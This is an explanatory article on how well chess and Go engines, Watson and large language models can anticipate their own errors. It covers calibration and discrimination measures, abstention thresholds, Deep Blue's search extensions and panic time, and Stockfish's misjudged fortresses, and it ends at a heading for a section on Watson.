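# Can machines recognise when they are about to make an error? Self-assessed confidence in game-playing and question-answering systems

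## What it means to anticipate an error, and how it is measured

Programs that play board games or answer questions often produce a confidence figure, an estimate of the chance that they will win or that their answer is right. A chess engine displays an evaluation of the position next to the move it recommends. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, computed a confidence rating for its answers and used it to decide whether to buzz. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, estimated its chance of winning at every move. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a percentage when a user asks how likely an answer is to be right.

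People would like to use a system's confidence as a warning. If confidence falls before a mistake, the program can search for longer, decline to answer or pass the question to a person. If it stays high, it does harm by making the mistake more convincing. The narrow question about machine self-knowledge that evidence can settle is whether a system's confidence differs when it is about to go wrong from when it is about to go right.

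Psychologists asked this about people and animals first. They call the ability to judge one's own mental performance metacognition, and *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews measures that compare confidence with accuracy trial by trial. Subjects can be tested even if they cannot speak. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming describes how David Smith of the University at Buffalo trained a dolphin called Natua to press one of two levers depending on whether a sound was high or low. Smith then added a third lever, which brought up an easier trial, and Natua learned to press it only when the sound was hard to classify. It is debatable whether the dolphin felt unsure, and Fleming thinks the animal evidence falls short of proving metacognition. But researchers can count how often a subject opts out of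 hard and easy trials, and they can do the same with a machine.

"Knowing when one is wrong" covers three separate abilities. The first is calibration, which means that a system's stated probabilities are right on average, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. The second is discrimination, which means that the system gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. The third is doing these things in time, before the system gives its answer or makes its move. A system can be calibrated without being able to discriminate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

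Terminology varies. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) uses "calibration" for the ranking of successes above failures, which most other authors call discrimination. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the same property metacognitive sensitivity. A model described as "well calibrated" may therefore have this property or be calibrated in the more usual sense, and a system can have one without the other.

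### Before the attempt and after it

A student can glance at an exam question and expect to solve it, or finish it and feel sure of the answer. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, describe a prediction of success as prospective and confidence in a choice already made as retrospective. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures both in a language model. Before the attempt, the researchers show the model only the question, ask how likely it is to solve it, from 0 to 100%, and tell it not to solve it yet. After the attempt, they show the model the question and its own answer, ask for the probability that the answer is correct, and tell it not to work through the question again.

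The prompts look much alike, but the quantities behind them differ. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ for its answer and $c=1$ for the event that the answer is right. Prospective confidence is then an estimate of

$$P(c=1 \mid x),$$

and retrospective confidence an estimate of

$$P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

If a model solves a problem on seven attempts out of ten, the correct prospective confidence is 70% on all ten attempts, including the three failures. The correct retrospective confidence could be close to 100% on the seven successes and close to zero on the three failures. Even perfect prospective confidence can therefore only sort problems by how often the model fails at them, not identify which attempt will fail. Finlay and colleagues use this difference in a training method. They reward the model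 when its prospective confidence matches its success rate over several attempts at the same problem, and when its retrospective confidence matches whether the one answer it gave was correct.

Confidence judgements made after answering are usually better than those made before, as one would expect given that they draw on more information. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave people anagrams, showed them a word and asked whether it was the solution. Confidence tracked accuracy in every condition, but less closely when people rated it before responding. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models, using nine sets of questions covering facts, logic and mathematics. In nearly all settings, confidence after answering was better calibrated and better distinguished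 right answers from wrong ones. The gains were mostly modest. They were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that are not apparent from the question, and smaller for factual recall, where there is little working to learn from.

It is harder to say what counts as "before" an attempt with recent models. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer questions, without letting them attempt the answers. On mathematics, the models trained for step-by-step reasoning tended to solve the problem in their reasoning text and then report on the result. This may be fine for someone who only wants a reliable number, but it is no longer prospective confidence, and it takes about as much computation as the attempt itself.

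Retrospective confidence can still prevent an error if it comes before the system commits to an answer or move. Watson, for example, found a candidate answer before deciding whether to buzz. Similarly, a chess program displays its final evaluation after choosing a move but before playing it.

### How a game program evaluates and searches

In a board game, the number comes from two processes, evaluation and search. Evaluation takes a single position and estimates how good it is. For decades, chess programs did this with a handwritten formula that added points for each piece and for a safe king, and deducted points for weak pawns. Many newer programs use a value network, a neural network that has learned from very many positions to estimate the chance of winning. Either method uses only the current position, and its estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a formula that mostly counts pieces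 will rate a position as level when one side is about to lose its queen.

Search makes up for this by examining possible continuations. Suppose a program has two candidate moves, and each allows the opponent two replies. After move X, the replies lead to positions evaluated at 80% and 30% for the program; after move Y, at 55% and 50%. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so X is worth 30% and Y is worth 50%. The program therefore plays Y, even though X has the higher average. Minimax search, the basis of classical chess programs, repeats this for more moves ahead, taking the highest value when the program is to move and the lowest when the opponent is. The number of lines multiplies with each extra move, so programs prune lines that cannot affect the choice. Once the program has found that Y is worth 50% and that one reply to X leaves it with 30%, it can skip the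 remaining replies to X.

Go has more legal moves than chess and fewer simple signs of who is ahead. The best Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which follows thousands of paths through the tree of possible moves. On each path, the program favours moves that have done well so far and moves it has rarely tried. It evaluates the position it reaches and adds the result to a running average for every move along the path. It then usually plays the move it has visited most and uses that move's average as its estimate of its chance of winning.

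The figure on the screen therefore depends on both the evaluation at the end of the lines and which lines the search reached, and it can be wrong for either reason. It also measures something different from a quiz machine's confidence. A program may show a 20% chance of winning because of a mistake thirty moves back and still find the best available move every time from then on, or it may show 90% one move before a blunder. To warn of the blunder, it would need a second number indicating that the first is unreliable in this position and likely to drop, which most game programs do not compute.

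### Where a question-answering system's confidence comes from

A question-answering system's confidence can come from a trained scorer, the probabilities of its output, or a number it states when asked. Unlike a game-playing system, it has no position to evaluate.

A trained scorer is a separate statistical model. It takes in evidence about an answer and returns a probability that the answer is right, having learned from earlier questions with known outcomes. Watson's confidence was of this type. A modern variant reads the interior of a language model. As the network processes text it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its hidden representations, and Kale fitted to them about the simplest scorer there is:

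$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ is a list of weights learned from questions marked right or wrong, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A scorer needs marked examples and may do worse on questions unlike them.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks is a natural measure of confidence. Free text is harder to measure because the model's probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The probability of any one wording therefore understates the probability of the answer. Finlay and colleagues note that these probabilities are estimates about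 tokens, not about whether the answer is correct. Researchers can also ask the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

The third way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This verbalised confidence requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the usual choice for commercial models. It is also the least constrained measure, because the model generates "90%" by the same process as any other text, and the number need not match its internal probabilities. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models that state their confidence are mostly overconfident, and stated numbers and token probabilities measure different things. Studies such as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore test the methods side by side.

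On the five open models in Kale's comparison, the scorer that read hidden representations came closer to the true success rate than the stated percentage did. It nearly halved the average error for factual recall and logic, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics as well. The network therefore contained some information about the coming result that the stated percentage left out. A finding about one source of confidence does not carry over to another, even within a single model.

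### Errors that more computation would reveal

Some mistakes come from stopping too early. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and correctly answers one. DeepSeek-V3 has difficulty partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. Spelling the word out removes this difficulty without requiring any new facts.

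Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A birthday cannot be deduced from other facts, so reasoning does not help the model if the date is missing from its training text or appears there only once. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

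Game-playing programs make both kinds of error. A program that overlooks a capture five moves deep will find it when given more time. But a program whose evaluation misjudges a whole type of position, such as a blocked one in which an extra piece is useless, may search ten times as many lines and still score the position at the end of each too highly, so the extra search makes the error look better supported.

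This difference affects which warnings are possible. If an error comes from haste, the system can detect it by also running the slower method and treating a disagreement between the two answers as a warning. When extra time doesn't help, variation across repeated answers can be a warning instead. The birthday answers varied, whereas a model that had stored the date would have repeated it. Errors that the system makes the same way every time are harder to detect, because neither more time nor repetition changes the answer. Only an outside judge, or something that has learned from past failures of that type, can flag them.

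### Three measures and ten questions

Suppose a system answers $n$ questions. For question $i$, it gives a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, often by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. In each group it compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right, and it averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

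$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A score of zero is perfect. A reliability diagram uses the same groups to plot accuracy against confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

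$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and the square has a purpose. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the system gives $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. Exaggeration costs points on average, and so does false modesty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

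AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The name comes from signal detection, but the quantity has a plain meaning: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr).$$

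A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

In a hypothetical test, two systems answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. System A reports 60% confidence every time. System B reports 95% on the six it gets right and 85% on the four it gets wrong.

| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
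|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| System B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

A has a single group, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has one group per stated value. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 on six answers and 0.85 on four, so its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.37$. Its Brier score is $(6 \times 0.05^2 + 4 \times 0.85^2)/10 \approx 0.29$. The right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

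System A is perfectly calibrated but foresees no errors. System B is badly calibrated, but it separates every failure from every success because it gives 95% confidence to its correct answers and 85% to its wrong ones. A scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, yet B's fault is preferable because it can be repaired. After enough marked questions, it becomes obvious that 85% from B means "wrong", and relabelling 95 as 100 and 85 as 0 brings its ECE and Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't help A, because its numbers don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC is unchanged by any rescaling that preserves the order of the numbers, so B's AUROC is 1 both before and after the relabelling.

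One experiment produced a system very close to System A. Finlay and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on mathematics problems. One training method, a simplified version of an earlier technique that takes the model's confidence before the reasoning starts, reached a low ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. The model solved 82.8% of the problems. A system that always gave 82.8% as its confidence would have a Brier score of $0.828 \times 0.172 \approx 0.142$, and the reported score was 0.143. Their own method had almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797, a difference that ECE alone would not have shown.

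The two measures can also rank systems in opposite orders. On trivia questions, a smaller model in the same study had an ECE of 0.276 and an AUROC of 0.763 before any calibration training. With the simplified technique, its ECE improved to 0.130 but its AUROC fell to 0.606, so whether the training helped depends on what the confidence score is used for. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence scores are often on the wrong scale but still fall in a useful order. That seems the right priority when the aim is only to anticipate errors, and calibration can be fixed afterwards.

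ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten of System B's answers go into one wide group from 80% to 100%, the average confidence is 91% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31 even though the system has not changed. AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are. If a strong game program makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 moves, an alarm that catches 16 of them but also goes off on one good move in ten will sound 114 times, and 98 of those alarms will be false. Discrimination that looks respectable on a quiz with 40% wrong answers may be of little practical use where errors are rare.

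### When it pays to stay silent

Confidence is useful only if it changes what happens next, and for a system that answers questions the simplest change is to say nothing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and silence earns 0. With probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,k.$$

This exceeds zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

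Suppose a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points, and abstaining scores zero. A system should then answer only if its confidence is above $k/(1+k)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Most exams for language models have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to work by Chow in 1970. Chow's version assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty to rejecting a case. This is equivalent to using a confidence threshold, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that a threshold of $t$ corresponds to a rejection penalty of $1-t$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use another equivalent form, in which errors score zero and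 abstaining earns partial credit of $k/(1+k)$. If abstaining earns three quarters of a point, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Under this rule, systems A and B both answer everything when the penalty is 1, and each scores $6 - 4 = 2$. With a penalty of 3, A's 60% confidence is below the 75% threshold, so it answers nothing and scores 0. Both of B's confidence levels are above the threshold, so it answers everything and scores $6 - 12 = -6$. With a penalty of 9, the 90% threshold happens to fall between B's two levels. B then answers the six questions it gets right, withholds the four it gets wrong and scores 6, the best result possible, while A again scores 0. Calibration protected A from a loss but could never raise its score above the average. B could reach a perfect score because of its discrimination, but only when the threshold fell between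 its two confidence levels.

All this assumes that the system applies the rule. Psychologists distinguish monitoring one's own performance from using that information to control behaviour, and van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for control in language models to be weaker than the evidence for monitoring. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, which raises the threshold from about 9% to 99%, but the models' readiness to answer hardly changed. A system can therefore produce a confidence score that signals a likely error and not act on it, so a test of confidence has to assess the score and its use separately.

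A chess or Go player has to move or resign, so it cannot abstain. In response to a warning, it can spend more of its remaining time on the position or steer towards positions that it evaluates more reliably.

### What counts as an error in a game nobody has solved

Every measure above requires the $c_i$, so someone must be able to mark each answer right or wrong. This is mostly easy for trivia but difficult for moves in chess or Go.

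In a finite two-player game with no dice or hidden cards, every position has a fixed value under perfect play: a win, a draw or a loss for the side to move. An error is a move that makes this value worse, such as one that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. If the game has been solved, one can look the value up. Researchers solved Connect Four in 1988 and draughts on the 8-by-8 board in 2007, and chess has complete tables for all positions with seven pieces or fewer. Full-size chess and Go are far too large for this. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, and nobody can say for certain whether a given opening move gives up a win.

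The strict definition would be awkward even if someone could apply it. In a lost position no move counts as an error, because none can make the value worse, yet some moves set the opponent hard problems and others make the win easy. A "70% chance of winning" is an estimate of how often this side would win against some kind of opponent, commonly one much like the program itself. It does not describe perfect play, under which the outcome is already fixed. An estimate calibrated on games between copies of a program may be quite wrong against a human, or against a program that seeks out its weaknesses.

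In practice, analysts use a stronger program to identify errors. They run a long search from the position before the move, then compare the program's estimated chance of winning after the best move it finds with its estimate after the move actually played. If the second estimate is lower by more than an agreed threshold, perhaps ten percentage points, they count the move as an error. The threshold is a convention, and the classification is provisional because a better program may later evaluate the move differently.

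The judge usually has to be stronger than the program being tested. A program that reviews its own moves with the same search will find no errors, because it will rate each move as the best for the same reason it chose it. With ten times the search, it will find captures it overlooked, but not the positions its evaluation misjudges at any depth. A weaker judge will mark some good moves as mistakes because it misses what makes them good. Human experts used to serve as judges, but they are now much weaker than the best programs in both chess and Go. Even a stronger program may make the same errors as the one being tested if their training was similar, and those errors will not be counted. The result of the game is a check that needs no judge, but it is coarse, because a single win or loss covers a hundred or more moves and a blunder that the opponent fails to punish is counted as a success.

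## Chess engines from Deep Blue to Stockfish

Chess programmers learned early that a program can give its position a good score because it is making a mistake. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the best-known cause of this the horizon effect. A program that searches to a fixed depth cannot detect a loss that comes one move later. If it can delay a loss past that depth, it scores the position as if it had avoided the loss.

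### A trapped bishop

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion turned computer scientist, gave the standard example in his 1974 thesis. Friedel (2020) sets it out in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. White has a bishop on a4, and Black's pawns on that side of the board are about to trap it. The program is playing White and searches three ply, where a ply is one move by one side. At the end of each line it runs a quiescence search, which tries out captures so that the program does not stop halfway through an exchange.

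The program first considers retreating the bishop to b3. Black pushes a pawn to c4, trapping the bishop, and after any third move the capture search finds that Black wins it. The program correctly scores the retreat as the loss of a bishop.

The program then considers pushing a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to capture the pawn. On the third ply, White retreats the bishop to b3. Black still threatens to trap the bishop by pushing its pawn to c4, but the quiescence search does not examine that move because it is not a capture. The program scores this line as the loss of one pawn and plays e5.

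Two plies later the threat is within the program's search depth again, and White is a pawn down. The program then delays the threat again by giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, turning a large advantage into a hopeless position.

The score gives no warning here, because it is higher for the blunder than for the retreat and drops only after the program has given the pawn away. An early remedy, which Berliner credits to the programmer Richard Greenblatt, was to search any new best line two ply further to see whether it still looked good. This saves the pawn in this example but would miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the search horizon could not solve the problem.

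### Extending forcing lines

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, could search much further ahead. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second during the match. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about 12 ply. They regarded this even coverage as a guard against simple errors, but wanted the rest of the search to be very uneven, because strong players follow a few critical lines much further than any machine could follow all of them.

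They extended forcing lines, in which one side makes a threat and the other has only one or two reasonable replies. These lines also produce the horizon effect. A player facing a loss can often delay it by giving check or attacking a queen several times, and a search that goes deeper along such sequences eventually gets past the delays and finds the loss.

Extending every forcing line in full would make the search endless, so Deep Blue rationed the extra depth with a system of credits:

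1. When a move was clearly better than all the alternatives, the program gave credit to the side making it. A move with no legal alternative could earn two full plies. Less clear-cut cases earned fractions, in steps of a quarter of a ply.
2. The program also gave credit for answering threats. To find a threat, it let one side pass and checked whether that side then quickly lost something.
3. Credit built up along a line until it passed a limit of 2. A side with 2.5 credits received one extra ply of search, and a side with 3.25 received two.
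4. Each side had its own account. When one side spent credit, the other lost the same amount, which stopped the main line from growing without end.

Campbell and colleagues tested search extensions on a position from game two of the Kasparov match, using a smaller version of Deep Blue. At the twelfth iteration, the longest lines reached an estimated 29 to 39 ply, but the extensions reduced search depth elsewhere by about two ply. An extension rule also applies only to lines it classifies as forcing, so a slow plan with no checks or threats gets no extra depth.

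### Panic time

Deep Blue's other remedy comes closer to detecting a possible error in advance. Like most chess programs, it searched a position to a shallow depth, then one ply deeper, and so on. Each round, called an iteration, produced a best move and a score. A sharp change in score from one iteration to the next is a sign that the earlier score was unreliable.

Before each search, the program set two time limits. The normal limit was roughly the time remaining divided by the number of moves left before the next time control. The panic limit was about a third of all the time remaining. With an hour left for 20 moves, the normal limit would be about 3 minutes and the panic limit about 20 minutes, ignoring the reserve the team kept for technical trouble.

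When the normal limit arrived, Deep Blue usually played its current best move. It kept searching if the score of that move had dropped by 15 points or more since the previous iteration. Writing $s_d$ for the score at iteration $d$, the condition was

$$s_{d-1} - s_d \ge 15.$$

The search then continued until the program found a move within 15 points of the old score, finished the iteration or reached the panic limit. It also continued when a partial result suggested that the best move's score was about to drop or that a new move was about to overtake it. The paper does not define a point, but it gives a 10-point bonus as an example in a scheme whose bonuses reached at most half a pawn, so 15 points was probably less than a pawn.

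According to Campbell and colleagues, these conditions arose often during a game, but Deep Blue used its full panic allowance only once in the 1997 match. The program therefore usually resolved the uncertainty before the allowance ran out.

The rule can catch an error that starts to show after one more iteration. It would have worked in Berliner's position, because a slightly deeper search reaches the pawn's arrival on c4 and the score of the pawn push collapses. It cannot catch a danger deeper than the program searches, because the score never drops. It also misses a slow decline, because five successive drops of 10 points add up to 50 without any of them meeting the condition. And if the evaluation misjudges a type of position in the same way at every depth, the wrong score stays steady and the program moves at the usual time.

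### Two games from 1997

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match. The game score in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows that Deep Blue moved its rook to d1 on move 44, in a lost endgame, and the game ended one move later. In a popular retelling, a bug produced this odd move, and Kasparov's camp took it as evidence that the machine had calculated extraordinarily far ahead. The record from the time offers little support for this story. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* describes the game without mentioning the move, and Campbell and colleagues' paper does not mention such a bug. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) does describe the machine as having several bugs and being easy for outsiders to misjudge.

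If the story is true, an expert mistook a malfunction for foresight. This is an easy mistake because a strange move from a strong program could come from deep calculation or a malfunction, and an observer would need the program's log, with its scores at each depth, to tell which.

The second game is much better documented. On move 37 Deep Blue could have won material with its queen, but instead played a quiet bishop move, Be4, that left Kasparov with no counterplay. Kasparov wrote afterwards that the machine had refused a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". During the match he suggested that people had been choosing moves for Deep Blue.

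Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three. It first preferred the queen move, but as the search deepened its score fell, because Kasparov would get good play in return for the material. The search then found Be4, which kept the gains without allowing him that play. Schaeffer and Plaat do not mention panic time, but the rule would produce this pattern of a falling score followed by a very long search. Kasparov was therefore partly right, since the machine did respond to danger, though it did so by comparing two scores. He also believed that no other program could judge the position correctly, but *Neural Networks for Chess* reports that programs of the period with good positional knowledge could find the move.

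Eight moves later, Kasparov resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape. Schaeffer and Plaat accept this analysis and treat Deep Blue's failure to prevent the draw as a critical error, while the Chess Programming Wiki lists the final position as "possibly drawn". Kasparov could not understand how a machine capable of Be4 had missed what he called an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that he had missed it too, and that the consequences of Be4 lay within Deep Blue's search horizon while the perpetual check lay a few ply beyond it.

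In a single game, Deep Blue's search caught subtle trouble on move 37 but missed a possible draw on move 45. A person would expect a player who sensed the first to notice the second. Deep Blue's alarm worked only to a certain depth, so when it did not go off, there could still be trouble beyond that depth. Kasparov missed the draw too, and resigned a game that he might have saved.

### What a score of +1.0 means

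Deep Blue scored a position by adding up points for about 8,000 patterns on the board, and the total could not be read directly as a chance of winning. Chess engines traditionally report such scores in pawns, so +1.0 means an advantage worth one extra pawn. Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the strongest in the world, now evaluates positions with a neural network. Its score has much less to do with counting pieces, so its developers redefined it. According to Stockfish's documentation, +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means that both sides are equally likely to win but a draw is almost certain.

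The developers get these percentages by playing Stockfish against itself and recording how often positions with a given score turn into wins. In September 2026 they refitted the curve to about 109 million positions from 2 million games, as recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). For a score $s$, with about three quarters of the pieces' total value still on the board, the new constants give

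$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-s)/0.199}}.$$

Replacing $s$ with $-s$ gives the chance of losing, and the remainder is the chance of a draw.

| Score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | under 0.1% |
| +1.0 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| +1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% |
| +2.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The curve is steep, so a score of +0.5 probably means a draw, while +1.5 probably means a win. It also shifts with the stage of the game. When the developers introduced win, draw and loss figures in 2020, they noted that a score of +1 was more likely to lead to a win early in the middlegame than late in the endgame (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533*, 2020).

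The 2026 refit changed only the scores Stockfish displays, not the moves it plays. A position it used to show as +0.78 now appears as roughly +1.00. Such relabelling can repair calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged. The percentages also apply only when Stockfish plays an equal opponent with about a minute per side. The documentation notes that a position with a negative score can still be won against a weak player.

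Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, has directly predicted separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019. Before then, its network produced one number, in which a draw counted as half a win, so 50% could mean either a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win. A sample output in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* shows a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. The older method would have merged these into an expected score of about 56%.

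The extra detail can be informative. In one drawn game from a championship final between Stockfish and Leela, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela put the chance of a draw below one half until about move 50. Stockfish's zero reflected the best play it could find, and Leela's figures showed how much could still go wrong. But the probabilities of a win, draw and loss are still a forecast of the result, and they do not indicate how reliable that forecast is in the current position.

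### A fortress scored as a win

A score fitted to millions of games can be right on average but badly wrong about a particular position, because the fit groups together all positions with the same score. Suppose an engine estimates a 99% chance of winning in each of 10,000 positions and wins 9,900 of them, so that it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If 20 of the other 100 positions were impossible to win from the start, the engine's estimate for each of those 20 was wrong by 99 percentage points, and no calibration test would reveal these errors.

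A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the opponent cannot break in, however large the opponent's material advantage. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one from a rapid tournament in which Stockfish played Leela, running a network that Monroe and Chalmers had trained. Leela was losing but built a fortress. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated the position as +7 in its own favour. Its score stayed above +3, which the paper equates with a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw.

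They later ran the position through their largest network without any search. It gave Leela a 76.3% chance of a draw, 21.5% of a loss and 2.2% of a win, and assigned 92.8% of its move probability to the only move that holds the draw.

Stockfish's error resembles the horizon effect, except that the event beyond its search depth is a draw. In a fortress the stronger side can shuffle its pieces indefinitely, and every line of the search ends in a position where it still has the extra material and a high score. Under the rules, the game is a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which is 100 ply away when the shuffling starts. The forum post *generalisation isn't actually that important* gives a constructed example in which Stockfish recognises the draw only once its search reaches this limit. Panic time would not help, because the score hardly changes from one depth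 to the next.

Monroe and Chalmers chose their example to show what their network does well, so it is weak evidence of how often Leela is right when Stockfish is wrong. According to the forum post, Leela does no better on such positions. A game from April 2025 offers mixed evidence. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes how Leela gave up its queen on move 47 to build a fortress in a position that Stockfish rated as an almost certain win. The fortress held, and the game ended in a draw on move 132. In *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, Uski's online post of the game, an older version of Leela chose the sacrifice at once but still gave White an advantage of 0.85. Another user's copy of Stockfish 17.1 scored the position after the sacrifice at +3.12, but at only +1.03 when the user played the game forward to move 80 and searched again.

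A spectator could use the history of an engine's score as a warning that the score is wrong. If a side is really winning, it should make progress, and its score should rise as it approaches checkmate. A score that stays at +3 for dozens of moves, or drifts down while nothing happens, is evidence that the engine has overestimated that side's advantage. Stockfish calculates its displayed percentages from the current score and the material on the board, so they don't reflect this history. KataGo, a Go program, was later trained to predict its own error directly.

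Engineers could probably make Stockfish better at fortresses. In the same online discussion, Crystal, a program derived from Stockfish, found the queen sacrifice within seconds and brought its score close to zero after a longer search. A commenter on the forum post gives a likely reason why Stockfish does not do the same. Every change must pass a test of playing strength in which the program plays itself, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not won enough points to justify the added complexity. Self-play may also hide the problem. If neither copy recognises a fortress, the losing side has no reason to aim for one, so the games used to set the percentages will contain fewer fortresses than games against other opponents.

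Selecting engines for strength therefore does not automatically make them better at recognising their own errors. Stockfish won the April 2025 match in which it misjudged the queen sacrifice, and a longer search, the usual remedy for a doubtful score, had already failed at 11 billion positions.

A second engine built on different principles offers a better check. If Stockfish shows +3 and Leela shows a likely draw, at least one of them is wrong, and an analyst knows to look closer. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a report on a championship match between the two engines, describes very large gaps between their scores as quite rare in recent finals. This may be partly because both engines are right more often. But the developers of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, used a strong Leela network to rescore the hundreds of billions of positions from which their own network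 learned. An engine trained on another's judgements is likely to inherit some of its mistakes, and the two will agree on those positions.

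## How Watson decided when to answer on Jeopardy!

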